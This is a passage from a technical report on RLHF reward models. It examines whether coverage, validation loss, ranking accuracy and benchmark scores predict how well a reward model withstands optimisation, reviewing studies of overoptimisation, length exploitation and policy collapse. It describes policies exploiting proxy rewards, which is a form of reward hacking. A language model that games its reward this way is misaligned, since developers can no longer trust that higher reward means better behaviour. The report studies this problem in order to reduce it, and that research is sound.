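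Shared cues are also a coverage problem. Suppose that length and informativeness each have an average squared difference of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The coverage term is about 1.0 for a policy that raises both by 1, but 7.1 for a policy that raises only length by 1. If the two features always changed together, the comparisons could not show which one people valued, and the term for length alone would be infinite. Adding comparisons between long, empty answers and short, informative ones would lower the term for length alone. However, if annotators prefer length for its own sake, the true reward in this theory includes that preference, and more coverage will not remove it.

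Zhu and colleagues analyse pessimistic estimation as a remedy. This method values each policy by the lowest reward it would get under any set of weights reasonably consistent with the data, then picks the policy with the highest such value. A policy in a direction that the data covers poorly gets a low value even if the best fit gives it a high score.

The guarantee follows in three steps. With high probability, the true weights are in the set, so the chosen policy's true value is at least its pessimistic value. That pessimistic value is at least as high as the optimal policy's. The optimal policy's pessimistic value is below its true value by at most a constant times the margin error times its coverage term, so the regret is also at most this amount. The data therefore need to cover the optimal policy well, but not every bad policy that optimisation might otherwise reach. The guarantee also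 holds relative to any other well-covered policy, which is useful if the optimal one is poorly covered.

Ordinary maximum likelihood has no such protection. Zhu and colleagues prove that in one problem with four possible answers, the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n greater than one. (Maximum likelihood fails in a similar way on the three-armed bandit in their later work on label smoothing.) In the four-answer problem, the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Both methods use the same fitted weights, so the difference in regret comes entirely from how they treat answers that the data cover poorly.

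The guarantee is much weaker when scores can be large, because the Bradley-Terry loss constrains large margins only weakly. The bound on the margin error is inversely proportional to the slope of the sigmoid at the largest score the theory allows. Ignoring a constant factor, the bound is about 5 times √(d/n) if that score is 1 and about 3,000 times √(d/n) if it is 8. Getting the same guarantee at 8 as at 1 therefore takes about 340,000 times as many comparisons.

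Real reward models also change their features during training, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not work directly with neural networks. They suggest that InstructGPT's KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy is a rough substitute, because it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover. This argument is reasonable when errors are moderate. But the penalty depends on how probable an answer is under the reference policy, and annotators may have compared very few answers of a fairly probable kind.

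Developers can also improve coverage directly by choosing new comparisons whose feature differences are poorly covered by earlier ones, as Zhu and colleagues' analysis suggests. In the rare-answer example, 100 comparisons chosen to include the faulty type would provide as many examples of it as 500,000 random pairs.

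## Does validation loss predict how well a reward model withstands optimisation?

Large differences in validation loss probably predict how well a reward model withstands optimisation, at least when they come from more data or a larger network. Small differences between reward models trained in the same way do not seem to predict it. There is little direct evidence, because a good test needs many reward models with known losses, hard optimisation against each one, and a gold reward to judge the results. The two experiments closest to such a test appear to disagree.

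### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how the gold reward changes as optimisation continues. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, they found that two simple formulas fit the average gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α mainly describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, with a gain of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd.

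Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold reward then peaks at 1.0 when the KL divergence is 4 nats. Halving β doubles the peak reward and moves the peak to 16 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well.

With 90,000 training comparisons and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The policy's size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. This is encouraging for predicting robustness from a reward model's loss, which contains no information about the policy. However, the comparison covered only two policy sizes.

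### Equal loss from different combinations of size and data

Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, even if one was a large network trained on little data and the other a small network trained on a lot. To test this, they trained reward models with many combinations of size and data and plotted each one's validation loss against the gold reward of its best-of-1,000 answers. They described the result as "some weak evidence" for the hypothesis.

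In this experiment, the gold model always preferred the answer it scored higher, so the labels had no noise and the noise floor was zero. Even so, reward models of every size stayed close to the chance loss of 0.693 when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and selecting answers with them barely raised the gold reward. Above that threshold, more data helped at every size, and larger reward models generally improved faster.

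A possible explanation for the threshold was that small datasets gave the network too few updates. Gao and colleagues tested this by training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons, which takes as many updates as one pass over 8,000. The results are averages over reward models of different sizes.

| Training | Validation loss | Fall below ln 2 | Gold reward after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 | Low |
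| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 | No change |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 | Substantially higher |

So the extra updates barely helped, while new comparisons helped a great deal. Validation loss correctly reflected this, since it barely changed when the gold reward did not change. But the number of distinct comparisons shows the same pattern without computing a loss. To show that the loss adds information, an experiment would have to vary the loss while holding the data constant.

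Best-of-1,000 also measures robustness incompletely, because it shows the gold reward at only one KL divergence, about 5.9 nats. For example, two reward models could have the following coefficients.

| Reward model | α | β | Gain at n = 1,000 | Gain at n = 60,000 | KL at the peak, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 4.0 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.085 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 12.5 |

At n = 1,000, C and D look equally good, but C is past its peak while D is still improving. So two reward models with the same validation loss and the same best-of-1,000 result could still perform very differently under stronger optimisation.

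Most points in the plot are also averages over several random seeds. This is reasonable for studying the effects of size and data, but it hides how much individual reward models differ, which matters because a developer usually has only one.

### Five reward models that differ only in their seeds

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, did look at individual reward models. They trained five, each with 44 million parameters, on the same comparisons and varied only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the labels and the gold reward. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

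After five passes over the data, the five reward models had slightly different validation losses. Coste and colleagues then ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. The reward model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did. The researchers concluded that these small differences in loss do not predict robustness.

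One such case refutes the rule that a lower loss always means a more robust reward model, but it is much weaker evidence that loss and robustness are unrelated. If they were unrelated, the model with the highest loss would be the most robust of the five a fifth of the time. A weak relationship in the expected direction would also produce exceptions like this fairly often.

The labels in this comparison had no noise. The researchers found elsewhere that overoptimisation was hard to observe without label noise, given the amount of best-of-n sampling they could run, so a reward model that showed no decline by 8.4 nats might have declined with further optimisation. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model, the gold model, replaced human judges, so neither result covers mistakes that the gold model shares with its proxies.

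### Why both results can be true

The two experiments vary the loss in different ways. Gao and colleagues changed the network's size and the amount of data, which can change the loss a lot, and then averaged over seeds. Coste and colleagues kept both fixed, so the loss varied only between seeds.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose robustness falls in a straight line as validation loss rises, with some random scatter around the line. Let r be the strength of the correlation across a wide range of losses. In a group whose losses have only u times as much spread, with the same line and the same scatter, the correlation is

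r · u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation is 0.9 over a wide range of losses and the seeds' losses have a tenth of that spread, the correlation among the seeds is only 0.2. With five reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Five seeds could therefore easily show no relationship, or even a reversed one, when loss is a good predictor over the wider range.

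Coste and colleagues' other results fit this reading. Like Gao and colleagues, they found that larger reward models and larger datasets led to better gold rewards. They also trained every reward model on the full dataset, reasoning that training on less data leads to higher validation loss and worse performance.

Small differences in loss may also come from causes that don't affect best-of-n. After several passes over the data, a reward model trained with one seed may give larger scores than a model trained with another, which changes the loss but not which answer ranks first. Rescaling each model's scores on held-out data before comparing losses would remove this effect. Even then, two seeds can make quite different mistakes on answers that are rare in the validation data, without visibly changing the average loss.

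In Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's experiments with label smoothing on summaries, reward models with almost the same loss also led to policies with quite different gold rewards. A developer who chooses between seeds based on a difference of 0.002 in validation loss is therefore probably making a random choice with respect to robustness. A fall of 0.03 after quadrupling the data is a much better sign that robustness has improved.

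A more decisive experiment would train reward models to the same validation loss in several ways, with many seeds for each, and optimise against them well past the peak of the gold reward. Gao and colleagues' plot comes closest, but it doesn't show individual seeds or the stronger optimisation.

### How the peak depends on the amount of data

If the loss predicts robustness mainly because it reflects the amount of data, it is useful to know how much additional data helps. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β change with dataset size. Aouad and colleagues propose a formula for the highest gold reward that optimisation can reach. They find that it grows roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

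Their theory treats the choice of an answer as picking one from a set of independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, about 2pM of the compared answers are candidates for it. A policy knows nothing about the remaining answers, so on average it can do no better than choose the best candidate. The expected maximum of N normal variables is at most σ√(2 log N) above their mean, which leads to the bound

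gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

A second limit is that a policy with a KL divergence of K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), however much data there is. The smaller of the two limits applies. Optimising far beyond log(pM) nats therefore cannot add much gold reward, and with an imperfect proxy it may reduce it.

The bound is nearly achievable. M comparisons are enough to rank about √(2M) answers completely by comparing every pair. Choosing the highest-ranked relevant answer then gives a gain of about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))). Since log √M is half of log M, this is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit when M is large. The result also holds for noisy labels, although a reliable ranking then takes more comparisons.

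The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained for one pass over its data. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold reward over a range of n. They repeated the analysis with exponential tilting, which reweights the same answers using the formula for the optimal KL-penalised policy. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gold reward that √(log M) explains.

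| Proxy | Labels | Best-of-n | Exponential tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The evidence for diminishing returns is strong. For the smallest proxy with exact labels and best-of-n, a straight line in M has an R² of only 0.571, and √M reaches 0.803. The evidence for √(log M) specifically is weaker, because log M reaches 0.990 in the same setting and fits slightly better than √(log M) for this proxy when the labels are noisy. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range. Doubling the data raises √(log M) by 0.13 at M = 600 and by 0.10 at M = 150,000, whereas it raises log M by the same amount each time. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies but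 could not distinguish the two formulas for the smallest.

The good fit also doesn't confirm the theory's account of why returns diminish. The theory assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset, but the experiments evaluated the proxies only on new prompts, so the proxies had to generalise from features of the text. The researchers also expanded the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so M = 600 covers two prompts and M = 300,000 covers a thousand. Some of the benefit they attribute to the number of comparisons may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts.

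Aouad and colleagues studied data quantity rather than validation loss. They report no losses for the fitted proxies and used validation loss only to choose a learning rate. The height of the peak also does not indicate how far the gold reward falls afterwards. A developer who stops at the peak needs a way to find it. The researchers could find it because they could compute the gold reward.

The noisy runs illustrate why losses measured on labels from different sources are hard to compare. Sampling the labels from the Bradley-Terry formula made 33.6% of them differ from the exact ones. By the method used earlier for annotator agreement, the noise floor on such labels is between 0.47 and 0.64, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. The floor for exact labels is zero. A loss of 0.64 could therefore be close to the best achievable on the noisy labels but poor on the exact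 ones. Equal loss could imply equal robustness only when the reward models are evaluated on the same validation set.

### Changing the training objective

Another way to test the loss is to change how the reward model trains while keeping the data and network the same. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* by adding a penalty that pushes the scores in each training batch to sum to zero. They argue that ordinary Bradley-Terry training makes the network's final internal states vary too much in length. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in one of these states, so an unusually long state can produce an extreme score.

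A sum of zero does not rule out extreme scores, because 50 and −50 also cancel, but the researchers report that the penalty reduces outliers and the variation in length. It also improved robustness in all four combinations they tested, which paired familiar or new prompts with answers from familiar or new language models. Here they use "overoptimisation" to mean that a reward model gets more accurate on familiar data but worse on new prompts or models, which is closer to what this report calls overfitting.

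When they also trained policies with reward models of 8 billion parameters, the penalty made answers 40% shorter and raised the win rate by 7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. This suggests that the policy was exploiting length less. But the regularised reward model was also over 5% more accurate on the complex comparisons in RM-Bench. The experiment therefore shows that the training objective can affect the policy, but it doesn't show that robustness improved while loss or accuracy stayed the same.

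*reWordBench* (2025) uses a different penalty, which encourages a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text. With this penalty, accuracy fell less when inputs were altered in other ways, except on safety prompts, which were largely missing from the training data. When the reward model was used to select answers or train a model to produce better ones, a language-model judge preferred the results to those obtained with an ordinarily trained reward model. Average loss on the original wording would not measure how stable the scores are when the input changes.

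Regularisation doesn't always help, though. *BaseReward* (2025), which presents a reward model for text and images, tested score centring with coefficients from 0 to 0.1 and an adjustment for answer length. The length adjustment brought no improvement on its own, and the default training uses neither.

### Which test losses fall with scale

The comparisons used to compute the loss may matter as much as its value. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using users' votes to determine which answer in each pair was preferred. They then computed the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on twelve test sets from other sources.

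| Type of test | What the comparisons involve | Loss as training data grows |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Answers with inserted errors, or well-written answers that are irrelevant or incomplete | Falls as a power law at every model size |
| Objective | Mathematics, code, factual knowledge and exact instructions | Falls on more of the test sets for larger models |
| Subjective | Preferences of people or AI judges | No clear trend |

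The adversarial sets come closest to testing for the faults that a policy might exploit, because they check whether a reward model can reject a polished but bad answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that such vulnerabilities may come from too little training data. This fits the finding that more data raises the gold reward after optimisation, but the adversarial sets don't directly test resistance to optimisation. People and language models wrote or altered the answers in these sets in advance, whereas a policy under optimisation searches for answers that a particular reward model overrates.

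How much more data helps also depends on its source. In a preliminary comparison, the researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter network separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites. Accuracy on RM-Bench was 72.5% with StackExchange, 60.9% with Quora and 60.7% with Reddit. A law based only on the number of pairs would predict the same accuracy for all three.

As the reward models trained on more data, they became more neutral about style, while some of the subjective test sets favoured longer or more elaborate answers. This may explain why losses on the subjective tests stayed flat, since a reward model that stops relying on length loses a useful cue when longer answers are favoured. If a developer's own validation data have the same bias, the loss may stay flat or even rise as the reward model becomes harder to exploit.

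## Do accuracy and benchmark scores predict the trained policy's quality?

Ranking accuracy predicts best-of-n results fairly well when the reward models being compared differ a lot. It predicts reinforcement learning results less well, and in some experiments hardly at all. Most studies test accuracy rather than loss. The standard benchmarks report accuracy, and it can be used to compare reward models with different score scales.

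### What accuracy implies for best-of-n

If a reward model's errors were pure random noise, its accuracy would determine how much best-of-n could gain from it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyse this case, assuming that each score equals the gold reward plus independent noise and that both are normally distributed. Let ρ be the standard deviation of the gold reward divided by that of the score. For two random answers to a prompt, ρ is also the correlation between their difference in gold reward and their difference in score. The reward model ranks them correctly with probability

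accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π

Best-of-n with the proxy achieves ρ times the gain it would achieve with the gold reward, whatever n is. Wen and colleagues compute the gain with the proxy numerically, but their integral has this closed form. Among n answers, the highest proxy score lies on average 1/ρ times as far above the mean as the highest gold reward does. Gao and colleagues' formula for selection on noise multiplies that distance by ρ² to give the selected answer's expected gain in gold reward.

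| Ranking accuracy | Share of the possible gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% nearly doubles the gain, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds less than a fifth.

Wen and colleagues also ran an experiment, because real errors are not pure noise. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different proportion of the labels for each. Each served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They then optimised a policy against each reward model and computed the share of the possible gain that each proxy achieved. With best-of-n, this share correlated at 0.75 with accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark. But the 90 combinations come from only ten optimised policies, so they provide much less information than 90 independent tests would.

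Proxies with similar accuracy also behaved quite differently. The gold reward hardly fell as optimisation continued when the gold model was the one trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies when the gold model was trained with 15% of its labels flipped. As explained earlier, independent normal noise cannot cause such a fall.

*RewardBench 2* reports a stronger relation, with a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' average benchmark scores and the average quality of the answers they chose. Each of 113 reward models chose among 16 answers per prompt, generated by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model. The prompts came from seven tests covering areas such as mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and following instructions. The benchmark's factuality questions were the best single predictor, and its mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics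 and coding especially well.

These 113 reward models had a wide range of benchmark scores, but a developer usually chooses among candidates with closer scores. A correlation of 0.87 falls to about 0.51 if the candidates' scores have a third of that spread, by the formula used earlier for reward models that differ only in their seeds.

### Weaker predictions for trained policies

When Wen and colleagues used PPO without a KL penalty instead of best-of-n, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64. They also ranked the policies for each gold reward and recorded the rank of the most accurate proxy's policy. They then averaged the reciprocals of these ranks. The average would be 1 if that policy always ranked first and 0.5 if it always ranked second. It was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO.

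*RewardBench 2* found a bigger difference between the two methods. It ran PPO with 17 reward models, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and averaged each policy's results over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies, which scored around 60. The paper reports the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide any decline later in training. The result is therefore better evidence of how good a policy can get than of how well a reward model withstands prolonged optimisation.

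This plateau held only when the reward model and the policy shared a lineage. Reward models built on Llama Instruct models produced much worse policies, and some with top benchmark scores did not improve the policy at all. This happened even though Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT have the same base model and differ only in their later training. Policies also did worse when the reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the PPO prompts, though the effect was smaller. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove the gap. The researchers advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model rather than download the reward model itself.

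The experiment does not show why lineage matters. Benchmark scores still predicted best-of-16 performance despite a mismatch, and the answers there also came from Tulu 3 8B SFT. A mismatch may therefore do harm only as training moves the policy further from its starting point, or the harm may come from how reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores.

In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how people judge the policy trained with it. They collected 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts, used nine reward models to pick the preferred answers, and trained one policy on each reward model's choices with direct preference optimisation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for blind comparisons of language models, then cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three unmodified models. The table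 shows each reward model's accuracy in predicting visitors' earlier choices on hard prompts, and its policy's rating. The original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a rating of 1178.

| Reward model | Accuracy on hard prompts | Policy's Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
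| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

Frick and colleagues conclude that accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor among the measures they tried. The two columns above have a correlation of 0.71. The thousands of votes make each rating fairly precise, but with only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.08 to 0.93. Without the two Athene models, the correlation is only 0.28.

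A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which favours longer answers, was right on 59.8% of the hard prompts. It beat three of the nine reward models, including OffsetBias, whose policy gained 22 points over the original. On questions with verifiable answers, the baseline had an average accuracy of 46% and OffsetBias 64%. Part of a reward model's accuracy on human choices can therefore come from a cue that a policy could exploit. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's weaker categories predicted the ratings better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category. But they compared many measures on the same nine reward models, so the best measure may predict the ratings less well than its correlation suggests.

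In this experiment, a reward model's lineage did not determine whether it improved the policy. InternLM2-7B-Reward improved the policy despite coming from a different model family, while the Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B did not improve it. But the training used a fixed set of the original policy's answers, which makes it closer to best-of-16 than to PPO.

### Why an accurate reward model can make training slow

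Razin and colleagues moved a gold reward's scores closer together. The modified reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the policy trained on it improved slowly. The reason is visible in the policy gradient, the direction in which methods such as PPO adjust the policy.

Suppose the policy chooses among a few possible answers and has one adjustable number θ for each, with π(y) proportional to exp(θ_y). Raising θ_y by a tiny amount ε moves a probability of επ(y)π(z) from every other answer z to answer y. Each such move changes the average reward J in proportion to r(y) − r(z). Adding up the changes and dividing by ε gives

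∂J/∂θ_y = Σ π(y)π(z)(r(y) − r(z)) = π(y)(r(y) − J)

where the sum is over all answers z. Training therefore favours answers that score above the policy's current average, and it moves faster when the gap is large and the answer is already common. The squared length of the gradient is the sum of π(y)²(r(y) − J)². This can't exceed the sum of π(y)(r(y) − J)², which is the reward variance. When the answers that the policy is likely to write all score about the same, the gradient is close to zero.

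For example, suppose a policy gives equal probability to three answers about sleep: a sound plan (gold reward 1), a short tip (0.5) and some bad advice (0). Reward model E ranks them correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, while reward model F scores the bad advice above the tip.

| | Reward model E | Reward model F |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for plan, tip and bad advice | 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 1, 0, 0.5 |
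| Ranking accuracy | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | 0.00007 | 0.17 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.005 | 0.24 |
| Initial rise in gold reward per unit of step size | 0.0011 | 0.028 |

Training with F raises the gold reward 25 times as fast. Its gradient is 50 times as long but half as well aligned with the gradient of the gold reward, because of the mistake about the tip. Both policies would eventually settle on the plan, which both reward models score highest. If F had scored the tip highest, training with F would have ended at a gold reward of 0.5. Accuracy therefore matters more in long runs, where the policy has time to reach the answers that the reward model overrates.

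Multiplying E's scores by 50 would remove its disadvantage here, but training with the squeezed gold reward was slow even though its overall scale matched that of the other reward models. A reward model can have a wide range of scores overall and still barely distinguish the answers that a particular policy writes. E might give −1 to an answer in the wrong language, for example, but this policy almost never produces one. Real training also estimates the gradient from a limited number of sampled answers, and scaling up the scores scales up the noise in that estimate. In the researchers' preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the pattern.

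In their main experiment, the researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs. Some pairs came from the policy and the rest from a public dataset of other models' answers. The table also includes the squeezed gold reward.

| Share of training prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
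|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

They trained a policy with each of the six reward models using RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. After one pass through the prompts, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. A simple average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

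The negative correlations depend partly on the squeezed gold reward, which the researchers built to be accurate but to train the policy slowly, and they note that accuracy is not always a negative predictor. Variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rank the five trained reward models in exactly the same order, so the experiment can't separate their effects among those models. The experiment does show that accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading. The reward model with the best accuracy on the dataset was the least accurate of the five on the policy's own answers and had the lowest variance.

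Reward variance also depends on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy and raised the proxy reward the most, but it raised the gold reward less than the others did because it was too inaccurate.

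### Choosing the test answers

Wen and colleagues tested reward models on the policy's own answers, as these results suggest doing, and found no consistent benefit. For best-of-n, the rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's performance was 0.64 with the policy's own answers and 0.75 with RewardBench's original ones, which came from a variety of models. For PPO, the figures were 0.65 and 0.61.

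The two studies probably disagree because they varied different aspects of reward model training. Wen and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels, which makes a reward model worse on all kinds of answers, so almost any test set would show the damage. Razin and colleagues varied the source of the training answers, which made a reward model better on one source and worse on the other. Public reward models differ in their training data as well as in label quality, so the source of the test answers probably matters for them.

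The quality of the test answers mattered more in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy best predicted the results of best-of-n when the test pairs contrasted middling answers with poor ones, and the results of PPO when they contrasted very good answers with middling ones. PPO moved the policy further, so its later progress depended on telling good answers from better ones. Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlations only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

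How well accuracy predicts results also depends on the prompts used to measure it. With best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results in mathematics, while the correlation for any other category of prompts was at most 0.34. With PPO, even accuracy on mathematics prompts barely predicted those results (0.15). The researchers suggest that different types of prompts affect one another during PPO because they all train the same policy.

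### Counting only the harmful mistakes

Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, but some mistakes have little effect on training and a few speed it up. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, derive this from the same gradient formula. If a reward model gives an answer the wrong score but the score is below the policy's average, training still pushes the policy away from that answer. A mistake about an answer that the policy almost never writes also has little effect at first, because the gradient is proportional to the answer's probability. (A very high score can still make such an answer common if optimisation continues for long enough.)

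Beneficial mistakes involve mediocre answers. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with gold rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. Training with the gold reward initially raises the excellent answer's θ at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 and the mediocre answer's at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre answer first and can stay there for a long time. If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, only the excellent answer's θ rises. Shang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the time this mistake saves grows without limit as the excellent answer's initial probability approaches zero.

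Harm-aware accuracy, which is based on these results, counts a test prompt as correct if each rejected answer scores below either the preferred answer or the average score of the policy's own answers to that prompt. A second version also gives more weight to answers the policy is likely to write.

The experiment testing these measures used RLOO to train four small policies with 13 reward models, whose scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark varied widely. A separate reward model supplied the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the rise in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Weighting by probability did not consistently improve the predictions.

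With 13 reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.55 to be significant at the 5% level, so the improvement for any one policy could be due to chance. Seeing it repeated across policies and datasets makes it more credible. The measure also works poorly when the rejected test answers are much worse than what the policy writes, because nearly every prompt then counts as correct, even for a reward model that can't rank good answers.

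Another approach is to check why a reward model prefers an answer. This is easier with a generative judge, a language model that explains its verdict before giving it. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compares two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, on three sets of answer pairs. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, checked the judge's explanation for each correct verdict against a reference explanation. A verdict is spuriously correct if the judge picks the right answer for the wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points.

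| Test set | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Spurious share of correct verdicts, Qwen3-14B | Spurious share of correct verdicts, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The researchers then trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each judge in the same way. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The two judges' accuracies had differed by less than one percentage point on every test set.

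Lai and colleagues also computed a fidelity score, the share of all pairs that a judge got right for an acceptable reason. Across the judges they used for training, this score correlated with the policies' average performance at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the test set. Accuracy's correlation with performance was only 0.22 to 0.38.

Much of this contrast comes from the one collapse. Among the policies trained with the other six judges, the listed final scores have a correlation of 0.65 to 0.81 with accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 with fidelity. Accuracy was therefore a reasonable guide to the ordinary differences between policies, but it failed to predict the collapse, which a developer would most want to foresee. Fidelity may have predicted it because a judge that relies on formatting gives the policy something easy to exploit. However, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and checked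 the judges against them, and a judge's written explanation need not describe what determined its verdict. This check also can't be used on a Bradley-Terry reward model, which gives no explanation.

### Why the correlations differ

The studies differ in more than the optimisation method.

| Study | Reward models or judges | Optimisation | Correlation between accuracy and results |
|---|---|---|---|
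| *RewardBench 2* | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Direct preference optimisation | 0.71 on hard prompts |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.64 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | RLOO | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | RLOO, one pass | −0.51 on the dataset's answers |

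*RewardBench 2* and Wen and colleagues provide the best evidence that the method matters. Each tested best-of-n and PPO with the same starting policy and found a weaker relation for PPO. Theory also supports this, since best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

The range of reward models tested explains some, but not all, of the other differences between results. Shang and colleagues chose reward models with widely varying benchmark scores and still found weak correlations. Wen and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation with PPO, but their reward models all came from the same network as the policy and differed only in label noise. Their design therefore excludes the differences in lineage and training data that can disrupt the relation when a developer compares public reward models.

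### What carries over to validation loss

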